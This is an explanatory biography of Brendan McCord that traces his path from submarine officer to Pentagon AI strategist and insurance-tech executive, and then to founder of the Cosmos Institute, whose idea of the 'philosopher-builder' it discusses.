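# Brendan McCord's career before the Cosmos Institute and what it contributed to the institute

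## Who is Brendan McCord, and what did he do in the Navy and in business?

The Cosmos Institute is a US nonprofit that funds research, grants, fellowships and teaching on artificial intelligence (AI) and human flourishing. Brendan McCord, its founder and chair, is a former submarine officer who later worked on AI at the Pentagon and then in the insurance business. The institute wants people who build technology to study philosophy, so that they ask what a technology is for as well as how to build it. It calls such people "philosopher-builders".

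The Cosmos Institute announced four programmes when it introduced itself to the public in 2024. The Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at the University of Oxford, led by the philosopher Philipp Koralus, was to turn philosophical principles into open-source software. The Cosmos Fellowship would place people who know both AI and philosophy at Oxford or a partner institution for between a term and a year. Cosmos Ventures would give grants for prototypes, following the model of the economist Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures. The fourth programme was teaching, through seminars, reading groups and public debates. The institute also holds lectures with the HAI Lab, the second of which was given by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Its newsletter passed 20,000 subscribers in April 2026, McCord told readers in *AMA with Brendan McCord*. Johnathan Bi, who interviewed McCord about AI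 and autonomy, says he and McCord run Cosmos together and that the work includes building AI startups.

McCord's earlier career went through engineering, the Navy, venture capital, government and insurance.

| When | What McCord did |
|---|---|
| Before the Pentagon | Bachelor's degree, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| After MIT | Officer on a US Navy fast-attack submarine |
| Before the Pentagon | MBA, Harvard Business School |
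| Before the Pentagon | Early-stage investor at Lux Capital |
| Before the Pentagon | Head of a deep learning team at a public-safety startup |
| Until 2019 | Head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, then work on the military's AI strategy and its new AI center |
| 2019 to July 2020 | President of Tulco Labs; first head of Altway Insurance |
| From July 2020 | President of the Acrisure Technology Group |
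| 2024 | Public launch of the Cosmos Institute |

His published biographies give no years for anything before the Pentagon, so the table lists Harvard, Lux and the startup in their most likely order.

Brendan McCord is easy to confuse with his brother Cameron, who also went from MIT to submarines, took a Harvard MBA and worked for Lux Capital. Spitzer's *All Systems Nominal*, a profile for the investment firm Sequoia, follows Cameron from the submarine USS Helena to a Navy liaison post in Congress, then to the defense company Anduril and to Nominal, the hardware-testing company he co-founded. It was also Cameron, not Brendan, who helped with a 2020 congressional report on technology and war that dealt with AI.

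### Submarines

The most specific account of Brendan McCord's naval service is *Brendan McCord*, a biography that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published while he was at the Defense Innovation Unit. He served on a fast-attack submarine, a type that hunts ships and other submarines and gathers intelligence. He spent more than 600 days underwater and completed two deployments to the European Command's area, categorized as "Chief of Naval Operations Priority One", after the Navy's most senior officer.

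From his Pentagon years to 2026, McCord has consistently given the exact figure as 610 days, or about twenty months, but his descriptions of the time under ice have varied. He told the University of Oxford (2025), in a podcast interview, that he spent the time "mostly under ice". Six months later, in answers to readers that the institute published as *Can old ideas survive the AI age*, he wrote "including under ice". The investor Joe Lonsdale mentioned Arctic missions in the notes to a podcast episode with him, *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, while CNAS mentioned only the European deployments. Submarine patrols are mostly secret, and none of these accounts names the boat, so an outsider cannot tell whether most of that time was under ice.

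### Venture capital and a public-safety startup

Between the Navy and the Pentagon, McCord worked in technology investment and then, or at about the same time, inside a startup. At Lux Capital, a venture firm, he invested in young companies in machine learning and other fields. He also advised a group that spun deep learning research out of Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering lab, into its own company. (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers and is the basis of most of today's AI.) DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded that research, so McCord had seen military funding lead to a commercial AI company before he took a government job. According to CNAS, the new company raised the funding it sought.

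The startup job was more hands-on. McCord led a team of deep learning researchers and software engineers at a company whose backers included Bill Gates and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies. In a 2019 interview on the podcast Eye on AI, he described the company as "trying to apply AI to public safety challenges". Neither he nor CNAS named the company, described its product, or called him its founder or chief executive. The last omission is relevant to a puzzle about his business record discussed later.

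McCord says he was in the audience when Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, called the present an inflection point for the military and AI, and that he took the speech as a call to join. He went to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, and left the Defense Department in 2019. When he gave the Eye on AI interview later that year, he was a special government employee at the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress.

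### Tulco and its insurance broker

McCord next worked for Tulco, a Pittsburgh holding company owned by the film producer Thomas Tull. Tull had made his fortune with Legendary Entertainment, the company behind *The Dark Knight* and *Jurassic World*. According to Bloomberg News' *Billionaire Who Helped the Dark Knight Rise Goes All-In on AI* (2018), Tull used data analytics to produce and market films, sold Legendary for $3.8 billion in 2016, and then tried a similar approach on ordinary businesses.

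Tulco held companies with permanent capital, meaning money it didn't have to return by a set date, and had its own AI laboratory to work for them. A venture fund, by contrast, usually takes small stakes in many companies and has to return its investors' money after some years. Tulco looked for industries that had made little use of new technology, bought into a challenger there, and sent in its data scientists. On Eye on AI, McCord called these industries "sleepy parts of the economy" and mentioned medical apparel, security and waste management. Those match three of the companies in Carnegie Mellon University's short biography *Thomas Tull* (2025): FIGS, which sells medical clothing, Edgeworth Security and Roadrunner Recycling.

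As president of Tulco Labs, McCord oversaw its machine learning engineers and data scientists, as well as its research partnerships with MIT and Carnegie Mellon. In June 2019 he brought in Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, to work out how its AI could be used in new products.

That arrangement was first used for insurance. In July 2019 Tulco and Acrisure, a large insurance broker from Grand Rapids, Michigan, formed a 50-50 joint venture called Altway Insurance. According to the companies' announcement, *Joint venture combines leading artificial intelligence engineering and industry’s fastest-growing insurance broker* (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2019), Altway would be a broker, so it would sell other companies' policies without carrying the risk itself. It would sell directly to consumers over the web, starting with people who get no benefits from an employer, such as gig workers. Software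 would tailor the coverage, compare the products and automate the purchase. McCord was to lead the company "at launch", with Eric Allen, a former AI researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma, as chief technology officer.

The partners expected a first product in mid-2020, but Altway seems to have moved faster. By the end of July 2020, Acrisure was reporting 24 consecutive weeks of growth of at least 10% a week, which means the growth began by mid-February. That compounds to at least a nearly tenfold increase, but Acrisure gave no starting figure, so Altway may still have been very small.

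### The sale to Acrisure

On July 29, 2020, Acrisure (2020) announced that it had bought Tulco's AI insurance business with its own shares, which made Tulco a significant minority shareholder. The announcement gave no price, but Insurance Journal's *Insurance Broker Acrisure Acquires Tulco’s Artificial Intelligence Insurance Business* (2020) cites a Bloomberg figure of $400 million. Bank Innovation's *Acrisure buys Tulco’s AI insurance business in $400 million deal* reports that this was Acrisure's largest purchase ever, and that the company had made more than 500 in the preceding few years.

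Acrisure probably didn't pay most of that money for Altway's customers. It already owned half of Altway, which had been selling insurance for perhaps half a year. Greg Williams, Acrisure's chief executive, talked mainly about Tulco's people and what their AI could do for the whole company. Acrisure had grown by buying local agencies and leaving them fairly independent, so it had many clients and a great deal of data in many separate places. A team that could use the data across all those agencies may well have been worth more to Acrisure than a young web broker.

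Acrisure made that team the core of a new division, the Acrisure Technology Group, with Tull as chairman and McCord as president. In December 2020 Acrisure reported that the group had assembled a large dataset on business and individual risks and was using AI to find sales opportunities and understand its clients' risks. McCord also spoke at the AI Summit New York, a trade conference, about how Acrisure combined human and machine intelligence in dealing with customers.

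### "Two AI startups"

McCord's later biographies describe these years differently. *Brendan McCord*, a page from the Mercatus Center, a research center on whose board he sits, describes him as "founding CEO of two AI startups that were acquired for $400 million". Big Think's *Brendan McCord* has the same sentence. Lonsdale says McCord built and led two AI startups, and also gives the $400 million figure. Going Big! Podcast's *Brendan McCord on Going Big with AI* says he built and sold two tech companies for "over $400 million". In his answers to readers in April 2026, McCord says he "sold two companies". None of these texts names either company.

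The price and the sequence both point to the Acrisure deal. Lonsdale says the two startups came after McCord's work on the Pentagon's AI strategy. That rules out the public-safety company, which McCord had left before he joined the government. If that is right, both startups must have been part of what Acrisure bought from Tulco in July 2020.

One of them is therefore almost certainly Altway. McCord led it from the start, so "founding CEO" is a fair description, though the 2019 announcement does not use that title for his role there.

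The second company is harder to identify. Tulco does not fit, because Tull founded it, was its chairman and chief executive at the time of the sale, and still held both posts according to Carnegie Mellon's 2025 biography of him. Tulco Labs is a better candidate, because McCord ran it and Acrisure wanted its skills. But his title there was president, the companies described it as Tulco's in-house laboratory, not a startup, and Acrisure announced the purchase of an "insurance practice" without mentioning the laboratory as part of it. The sale may have included another insurance company, since Acrisure referred in December 2020 to Tulco's "insurance businesses", though its press office may have used the plural loosely. Carnegie Mellon also lists BlueNote AI in Tulco's portfolio, but that doesn't show that McCord ran it or that Acrisure bought it.

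The $400 million was the reported value of a single transaction, in which Tulco was the seller and took payment in Acrisure shares. Since Tulco and Acrisure owned all of Altway between them, any gain of McCord's presumably came through a stake in Tulco or an arrangement with it, and the companies published nothing about either. An executive might naturally say he "sold two companies" when the businesses he ran changed hands, but a reader could take the phrase to mean that he owned them.

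The public record does not show which two companies are meant, or what post McCord held in the second. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since a short biography would leave out details such as a holding company, a joint venture and a share swap, and websites copy one another. Documents from 2019 and 2020 show that McCord ran an AI laboratory, started an insurance broker with it, and became president of Acrisure's technology division when Acrisure took over the business.

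## What did McCord do at the Pentagon, and how far did he found its AI center?

McCord was head of machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), known until 2018 as DIUx, which looks for commercial technology the armed forces can use and pays companies to build prototypes. He told Eye on AI that he began with open-source projects and moved on to tools for specific military problems. That work led him into strategy and into the formation of a new team, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

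### Open projects at the Defense Innovation Unit

One of the "big datasets" McCord mentioned was almost certainly xView, a collection of satellite photographs for training software to recognize objects from above. Such software learns from images in which someone has marked the objects, and few satellite images of this kind were public in early 2018. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) presented about a million marked objects in 60 classes, spread over more than 1,400 square kilometers. Each pixel was 30 centimeters wide on the ground, so the smallest objects, about three meters long, were ten pixels across.

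Annotators drew a box around every building, truck, ship or aircraft they could see. They checked one another's work, then supervisors checked it, and experts compared samples with their own labels. A batch passed only if the annotators had found 95% of the objects the experts had marked, and if at least 75% of their boxes were correct. The task was hard for the software of the time. The best baseline model scored 0.26 out of a possible 1 and almost never found pickup trucks.

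McCord is the last of the paper's eight authors, three of whom worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the government. In machine learning, the last author listed is often the person who oversaw the work. That would fit his post, though the custom alone doesn't show what he did.

He also said that his team "pursued world speed records for training deep neural nets on public infrastructure". Teams usually competed to train a network to 93% accuracy in the shortest time on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs. The timeline in NVIDIA's *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses* starts with a Stanford run that took 13 days. DIUx took 14 hours in January 2018, and by April Google had cut the time to half an hour using its own special chips, which outsiders could not use.

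That August, Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, reported a run that took 18 minutes and cost about $40. Jeremy Howard, of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had worked with his former student Andrew Shaw and with Yaroslav Bulatov, a researcher at DIU. They rented 16 machines from Amazon, with 128 graphics processors in all. They began training on small versions of the pictures and moved to larger ones as the network improved, so the early, rough stage of learning took less computation. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to a square when the network made its predictions, which cut the time to reach the target by 23%. DIU's software started and monitored the machines.

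McCord's qualification "on public infrastructure" is accurate, and it is necessary because the Chinese company Tencent had already trained a model on ImageNet in under seven minutes, using 2,048 processors. Howard credits Bulatov and does not mention McCord, who presumably had a managerial role.

McCord said less about the planning tool, which he described as "non-deep learning, imperfect information, game-solving AI". Poker is a game of imperfect information because players can't see each other's cards. A good poker program has to work out what its opponents might hold, and sometimes has to bluff. Military planners face a similar problem because they can't be sure of an enemy's forces or intentions.

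McCord was probably talking about Strategy Robot, a startup founded by Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon. Sandholm and a doctoral student, Noam Brown, had built Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals by $1,766,250 in chips, according to *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. In August 2018 the startup won a two-year Army contract worth up to $10 million "in support of" DIU, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. The technique, office and date all fit McCord's description, but neither he nor the WIRED report makes the connection.

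### Google and Project Maven

McCord also "helped manage the Google effort" in Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone imagery with machine learning. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, explained its origins to a Stanford class in 2020, in remarks that Steve Blank, one of the teachers, published in paraphrase. Shanahan said that analysts were watching video for twelve hours a shift and still could not get through it all, and that the military's laboratories had nothing ready to use. DIUx and others pointed out that YouTube took in enormous amounts of video every day, so Shanahan's team turned to commercial companies.

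Google's part was a computer vision tool to pick out objects for the analysts. Maven first updated its algorithms within four or five months, and later did so about every two weeks in some cases. The updates were needed because software trained on one set of pictures often failed on another. Pictures from Afghanistan, for example, showed women in full-length burqas, which had not appeared in the training data.

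Google's employees protested against the work, and the company withdrew in 2018. A year later, McCord said the Pentagon "probably took steps forward and took steps backward". He still wanted the government and technology companies to work closely together, but he thought the government should attract companies with important problems, shared values and its buying power rather than compel them. The evidence for his role in Maven is his own account, in which he claimed only to have helped.

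### The 2018 strategy

By the spring of 2018 the Pentagon had many AI projects and little idea how they fitted together. MeriTalk reported that Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a House committee he had heard of "592 separate AI-related projects". In 2019 McCord gave the number as over 600, which may be the same count rounded up or a slightly later one.

McCord was bothered that every project had its own way of handling data, writing software, getting it to users and buying what it needed. A team that had solved one of these problems could not easily pass the solution on, so the next team paid to solve it again. He thought the deeper cause was that the department had treated AI almost entirely as research for about fifty years. DARPA had done that research very well, but nobody was responsible for getting the results into use across the military.

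McCord described three parts of the strategy's answer:

1. The department would build a common foundation once, and separate projects could then flourish on top of it.
2. A small team would take one specific problem, work directly with the people who had it, and put something simple into their hands early. The team would then improve it and extend it until the whole area of work had changed.
3. The department would aim to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

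The unclassified summary that the Department of Defense published in February 2019 supports his account well. His first point is close to a heading about "a common foundation that enables decentralized development and experimentation". The foundation was to consist of shared data, reusable tools, common standards and cloud computing. The department wanted experiments to be decentralized because it expected the most important uses of AI to come from people in the field, far from central offices and laboratories.

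On the second point, the summary describes the same method as McCord: start with a few uses, learn from failures while their consequences are still small, and then scale up. The summary refers to "cross-functional" teams, though, while McCord spoke of small ones.

The ethics section describes planned work more than it sets rules. The department promised to consult outside experts and draft principles, fund research on AI that has fewer accidents and can explain its decisions, and look for ways to reduce civilian casualties. The firmest rule it cited was an existing 2012 directive that requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

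McCord's three points leave out two of the summary's five main commitments, to train the workforce and to work with companies, universities and allies. They also leave out much of the department's motive. It warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened American advantages, and it wanted AI in order to "prevail on future battlefields". McCord discussed China at length elsewhere in the interview, so he probably left the motive out here because the question didn't call for it. The full strategy remains classified, so readers can check his account only against the part the department published.

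### How the Pentagon set up the center

The idea of a central AI organization predated McCord's strategy work. The Pentagon had been considering one since October 2016, according to Futurism. In April 2018 the defense secretary, James Mattis, told Congress that he was looking at "a joint office" to pull the department's AI efforts together. A few days later, Griffin said his staff were still deciding who should lead it, where it should be and which projects it should take on, according to Military Times' *Pentagon developing artificial intelligence center* (2018).

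On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan, who is not the general of the same surname, signed the memo that created the JAIC. He assigned Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, to set it up. The center would coordinate AI projects above $15 million a year, and smaller ones would stay with the service or agency that ran them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). It would also take over Project Maven and start its first large projects, the National Mission Initiatives, within 90 days, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). Patrick Shanahan approved the classified strategy that same month, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).

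The National Mission Initiatives linked the two in practice. Each was supposed to change one area of military work and leave behind data and tools for later projects. McCord thought the decentralized model would be hard to start without a first wave of these initiatives, because someone had to build the foundation before others could use it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says the memo's list included predictive maintenance, disaster relief, the health of service members and business processes. In March 2019, Shanahan gave a Senate subcommittee a somewhat different list of early examples in his statement, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019). He kept maintenance and disaster relief and added the analysis of surveillance imagery, which included Maven's work, and the detection of intruders on military networks.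 The maintenance project began with H-60 helicopters because the military already had enough data on them to train a system to forecast faults. The disaster project reused Maven's tools to help with wildfires and hurricanes.

McCord presented the new center in public two weeks after the memo, at a meeting of the Defense Innovation Board in Mountain View, California. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the board, a group of outside advisers to the defense secretary. *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018), an official report of the meeting, lists McCord's four themes: turning the technology into decisions and results, improving partnerships, attracting talent, and supporting the National Defense Strategy.

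He also announced the work on ethics at the meeting, soon after Google's employees had objected to Maven that spring. *DoD Seeks to Establish AI Development Principles; Brendan McCord Comments* (Martin, 2018) reports that the department would ask the board and others to help it develop principles for the military use of AI. McCord said the department's focus would include "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety". The work continued after he left, and General Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that the JAIC was helping the board to prepare the principles.

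### Architect, founder, author

Biographies and press reports have called McCord the center's "chief architect", "founder" and "principal founder", and "an author" or "author" of the strategy. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

"Chief architect" has the best support. Defense Daily's *Lead Official Details Mission Of Pentagon's New AI Center* used the title when McCord explained the center's first projects at an Nvidia conference, so it was already in use while he was speaking for the JAIC. It may have been informal, since in July 2018 the Pentagon still identified him as head of machine learning at DIUx. But the department is unlikely to have sent him to explain the center to Schmidt's board two weeks after its creation unless he had been closely involved in designing it.

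"Founder" is harder to judge because several people have a claim to it. Formally, the founder was Patrick Shanahan, who signed the order, and Deasy had to carry it out. General Shanahan and Deasy both described the founding to Congress this way. Neither mentioned McCord, but witnesses in such testimony usually name the officials responsible for a decision rather than the staff who prepared it, so the omission is weak evidence against him.

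Blank writes that General Shanahan "founded" the center. In Blank's paraphrase, Shanahan recalls that somebody signed a memo telling him to set up a joint AI center with no people, no money and nowhere to put it. If that was the situation when he arrived, it would be hard to credit anyone earlier with founding the center.

The dates suggest otherwise. General Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that he had been director for a little over two months. He therefore took over around the new year, six months after the memo. Deasy had already told a House subcommittee on December 11, 2018, that the center had nearly 30 people and was "up and running", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). The general's description fits June 2018 much better than January 2019. He was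 telling students a story about startups two years later and may well have mixed up the two dates.

Others therefore did the early work of founding the center before its first director arrived. McCord spoke for the center during that time and is a strong candidate for one of the main people behind it. But Deasy did not name the 30, and nothing in the testimony or the press reports ranks McCord above the rest of them. It is fair to call him "a founder". He may have been the "principal founder", but someone who worked there would have to confirm it. Calling him "the founder" leaves out too many people, including those who proposed such a center before he worked on it.

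The published summary of the strategy names no authors, which is normal for a government document, so it doesn't show whether McCord wrote the strategy. The host of Eye on AI introduced him as the man who "wrote" it. When asked what it meant to be the strategy's architect, McCord answered that "we created a strategy".

The wording offers some better evidence. In July 2018 McCord told the board that AI could be "an enabling layer across nearly everything". He listed what it might change: maintaining equipment, perceiving the environment, training people, defending networks, running back offices, giving humanitarian aid and responding to disasters. Eight months later General Shanahan used the same phrase and list, in almost the same order, when he addressed the Senate. McCord's words about ethics and short- and long-term safety also appear, barely altered, in the published summary.

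The later writers may have borrowed from McCord, or all of them, including McCord, may have drawn on the classified strategy or on talking points someone else had prepared. Either way, he was close to the drafting, and together with his own account this makes it safe to call him "an author." He is much less likely to have been "the author" of a document that covered the whole department and needed the deputy secretary's approval.

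### After the Defense Department

McCord left the department in 2019 for Tulco but kept advising the government. Early that year he traveled in the Philippines and Thailand with US special operations forces, in a group of investors and AI experts advising the head of Special Operations Command on new technology. At the National Security Commission on AI, he was a special government employee, a status for people who work for the government temporarily or part-time, which let him keep his job at Tulco.

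Congress had created the commission in the same 2018 defense act that required the Pentagon to plan for putting AI into use. It was an independent body assigned to examine the country's position in AI, including research, talent and the ethics of military uses. Schmidt chaired it alongside Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. McCord called its members "that group", which suggests he worked for the commission but did not sit on it. He expected its recommendations to stay close to national security, while his own proposals in the interview went well beyond it.

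The Pentagon replaced the JAIC with a Chief Digital and AI Office under an order of December 2021. In August 2025 it moved that office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, a change the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent also reports that later that month the office's website listed only two leaders and spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

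## How does McCord say his career led him to found the Cosmos Institute?

McCord discovered philosophy in about 2021, by his own account, two years after he left the Defense Department. He gave his fullest account on an Oxford podcast in late September 2025, with Caroline Green of the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. In the transcript, McCord and Green's *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), he says he "didn't discover philosophy until four years ago", after he had sold two companies and had a second child. He wanted to know what it means to live well, because he had to decide what to do with the rest of his career and what example to set for his children.

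He had told much the same story in a talk at the University of Austin, no later than March 2025. Opportunity Now's *AI entrepreneur–philosopher on how the free market consolidates individuals' knowledge* includes excerpts in which he says the child's birth and the sale happened "three years ago". The dates are imprecise but roughly consistent. His second child was four when he spoke to Green, so the child was born between the autumn of 2020 and the autumn of 2021. Acrisure bought Tulco's AI insurance business in July 2020, and the timing is further evidence that he means this sale.

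### The sheet of paper

McCord described the turning point in more detail in April 2026, when he answered questions from the newsletter's readers. One night, he wrote, after putting the children to bed, he asked himself whether he could write what he believed on a single sheet of paper, and he couldn't. He told Green that he had found only a "cocktail party level understanding" of his own principles, and that they were not coherent. He now recommends the exercise to beginners because the gaps show them where to start reading.

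A reader asked McCord which experiences outside academic life form people well. He named three: the household he grew up in, his time on a submarine, and fatherhood, which he thought had probably formed him most deeply. His mother was a conservative Catholic from a military family, and his father was a left-leaning pacifist. They agreed on almost nothing in politics, but both taught him to care about something beyond himself. He told Green that from the age of ten he had expected to serve in the military, and that philosophy later let him "tutor that impulse", by which he meant using reason to decide where to direct his sense of duty.

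McCord learned about standards on the submarine. Nobody on board can leave, and one person's mistake can kill another, so the crew has to meet demands regardless of anyone's preferences. McCord thinks this teaches service, competence and mutual reliance in a way that is hard to simulate. In mid-2026 he drew another lesson from the Navy in the Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*. The crew kept "religiously" to a standard set by Admiral Rickover, who founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and died years before the boat's launch. McCord saw this as an example of people looking up to a standard they had not made and would not have considered lowering.

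A submarine is an odd model for someone who cares so much about human autonomy, since a sailor at sea can't set the rules or go home. In the same essay, McCord contrasts a good teacher, who sets questions so that students can one day set their own, with a power that keeps people comfortable and content to depend on it. A submarine may still fit his view, because a strict crew is a good teacher by this test if its sailors come out more capable, though McCord does not apply the argument to the Navy himself.

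He is also cautious about trying to reproduce the experience. He told his readers that the best formation is often a by-product, and that people can build the conditions for it but usually can't force it. That is awkward for an organization that calls itself an academy. He wrote in Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025) that forming philosopher-builders would probably take an intensive program of several months, which would "require new thinking".

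### From reading to an institution

McCord had taken one philosophy course at MIT and disliked it. This time he began with the ancients, moved on to the Enlightenment and the American founding, and then read modern debates. He told Green that Plato's Socrates asks deep questions in plain language, almost as a child would, while much academic philosophy since the mid-twentieth century seemed to him advanced but narrow. He prefers to read alone, but he found he got far more from the books once he discussed them with a group. His institute ran fourteen seminars in 2025.

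Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and political philosopher, is the modern thinker McCord recommends most readily to technologists. Hayek started from the problem that each person knows things about their own abilities, wants and circumstances that no central planner could collect. In a market, people pursue their own ends and adjust when their plans conflict, so everyone benefits from knowledge they don't have. McCord thinks this argument can lead engineers into political philosophy because it is about how a system stores and uses knowledge.

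The institute's name also comes partly from Hayek. In the Austin talk, McCord explained that ancient Greek had one word, *taxis*, for order that somebody imposes from above and another, *cosmos*, for order that grows out of many separate actions, as a language or the common law does. He chose *cosmos* because he wanted the organization to think about bottom-up solutions.

One idea McCord took from Hayek seems to conflict with his later warnings about AI. Hayek quoted the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who thought civilization advances as people become able to do important things without thinking about them. McCord praised the remark in Austin and said that technology that takes over some of our thinking can be very valuable. But he told Green that he worries about people handing their decisions to AI. He reconciled the two views by considering what a person gives up. He doesn't much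 mind being a bad navigator, but he thinks people who stop deliberating about their own ends lose something they need to flourish.

After his reading and before the institute, McCord was a visiting fellow at St Catherine's College, Oxford, and the first Entrepreneur in Residence at the Mercatus Center, and Opportunity Now also lists a research affiliation with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. His biographies don't date these posts, so it is unclear whether he got the idea for an institute at Oxford or already had it when he arrived.

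McCord was calling himself the institute's founder by March 28, 2024, when he appeared on the podcast Infinite Loops. Majic Predin (2024) reported in *Bridging Philosophy And AI* that the institute launched publicly that September. In his launch post, McCord gave a less personal reason for founding it. Earlier that year, he had looked at the debate on AI and found pessimists who wanted to halt the technology and accelerationists who treated progress as an end in itself. He thought both groups overlooked what makes a human life go well. He also told Green that this was "part of what motivated me", so the two explanations are compatible. His private search made him care about the question, and the public debate persuaded him that too few others were asking it.

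McCord told Green that when he designed the institute, he looked at places that had trained people for a particular moment. His examples were the mathematics course at Cambridge, whose graduates he credits with preparing the second industrial revolution; the MIT Radiation Laboratory, which turned physicists into wartime inventors; and the University of Chicago, whose economists became reformers around the world. He concluded that a school could have a large effect by turning people with theoretical training into people who change things.

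McCord also put his own money into the work. When Green remarked on this during the interview, McCord answered that other philanthropists "need to get in the game". The clearest sign of his funding is the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI at Oxford, held by Philipp Koralus, the head of the HAI Lab. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, McCord refers to "our founding support" of the lab and the endowment of the chair. The announcement gives no sums and does not separate his money from the institute's. The institute also has other donors, whom he thanks in his 2025 letter.

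### Why technologists need philosophy

McCord complains that technologists rarely decide for themselves what their work is for. He told Green that they concentrate on the puzzle in front of them and on a narrow reading of what the market demands. Their other ideas about the work's purpose come from friends and colleagues, in Silicon Valley or elsewhere. He thinks this is no longer good enough when AI systems shape how so many people think.

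He and Kushal Kansagra made the argument in *The Philosopher-Builder*, an essay dated July 16, 2025, in the Cosmos Institute archive. They argue that a technical goal always contains a moral judgment, even if nobody has stated it. For example, AI companies often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A team that only tries to raise those ratings has assumed that what people like at the moment is good for them. McCord and Kansagra also blame venture capital, which they say has given up courage in favor of producing "unicorns", startups worth over a billion dollars.

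McCord had been a venture investor at Lux. His team at the Defense Innovation Unit had tried to set speed records for training neural networks, and Tulco, where he also worked, had chosen industries largely because they had been slow to adopt technology. He doesn't criticize any of these jobs by name, but they resemble the work of the people he describes as taking the next hard problem, or the next gap in the market, as their purpose.

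A philosopher-builder starts from explicit moral commitments, keeps examining them and then builds something that puts them into practice. The essay's model is Benjamin Franklin, who believed that knowledge should not belong only to clergy and aristocrats. He therefore set up a subscription library in which ordinary people pooled money to buy books. An AI tutor built in the same spirit would help students get through tests quickly, but only to free time for deeper inquiry.

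The term "philosopher builder" took a while to settle. In its 2024 launch post, the institute wrote of technologists "equipped with deep philosophical thinking", and in Oxford's announcement Koralus wrote of "philosopher-technologists". By that December, Lonsdale was using "philosopher builders" in the title of his podcast episode with McCord. McCord writes in his year-end letter that the institute named the type in July 2025. The essay dates from that month, but the phrase was already in use. He had expected it to appeal to a few hundred people, and was surprised when founders he admired wrote to him that it described what they were trying to do.

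McCord also thinks such founders will build more successful companies. He told Green that the typical startup founder has released a product quickly and kept changing it until it sold, an approach he associates with the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He expects the advantage to shift to founders who start with a bold idea and use it to attract talent, money and customers. His example was Vitalik Buterin, who started the blockchain platform Ethereum with a white paper so compelling that some very good people worked on the project for free.

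The essay also cites Notion, which lets users organize their own thoughts, Substack, which lets writers keep their subscriber lists, and the Bloomberg terminal, which helps traders make quick decisions. These products show that a company can make money without trying to capture as much of its users' attention as possible. They are weaker evidence that philosophy shaped their design, because all three earn most of their money from paying customers rather than advertisers, which may explain the design just as well. The essay also doesn't discuss thoughtful founders who failed. McCord's own companies don't support the argument, because he sold them before he took up philosophy.

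Two of his other statements weaken the commercial claim. He told Green about a former OpenAI research leader who came to the HAI Lab to study how machines might help people cultivate virtue, and said nobody could really make a business case for that question. According to the Cosmos Institute's *What will you build for?*, published in March 2026, he also told the 120 people at the institute's first symposium that nobody in the world was yet a philosopher-builder. A few months earlier, he had reported in his letter backing "8 philosopher-builders" to start companies. If the philosopher-builder is still an ideal, nobody can yet know how companies started by philosopher-builders will perform.

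McCord has a stake in the answer, because a sister organization, Cosmos Holdings, incubates and invests in "philosophically-driven startups", as Bi explains in *Introducing Cosmos*. The fund also partly answers an objection raised in The New Atlantis. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* accepts that the moral formation of programmers is the right place to start, but argues that AI also needs companies that put conditions on their pursuit of profit. A programmer with good principles may have little say in what an employer builds. Founders have more say, though they still need customers and investors.

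### The part he gives to the Pentagon

McCord's biographies feature his defense work prominently, usually just after his companies. The Mercatus Center page and the speaker biography for the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, a 2026 Oxford event, both use that order. Lonsdale instead put the submarine and the military's AI strategy first.

McCord leaves out the Pentagon when he describes his career to Green. He goes from MIT to the submarine, then to his children and the sale of his companies. Green had mentioned his national security work in her introduction, but she asked how he had gone from AI and entrepreneurship to philosophy, which may have steered him away from it. He brings up defense only as history, when he mentions the Radiation Laboratory's help in the Second World War. *The Philosopher-Builder* praises the pioneers of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but doesn't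 mention that the Pentagon funded it.

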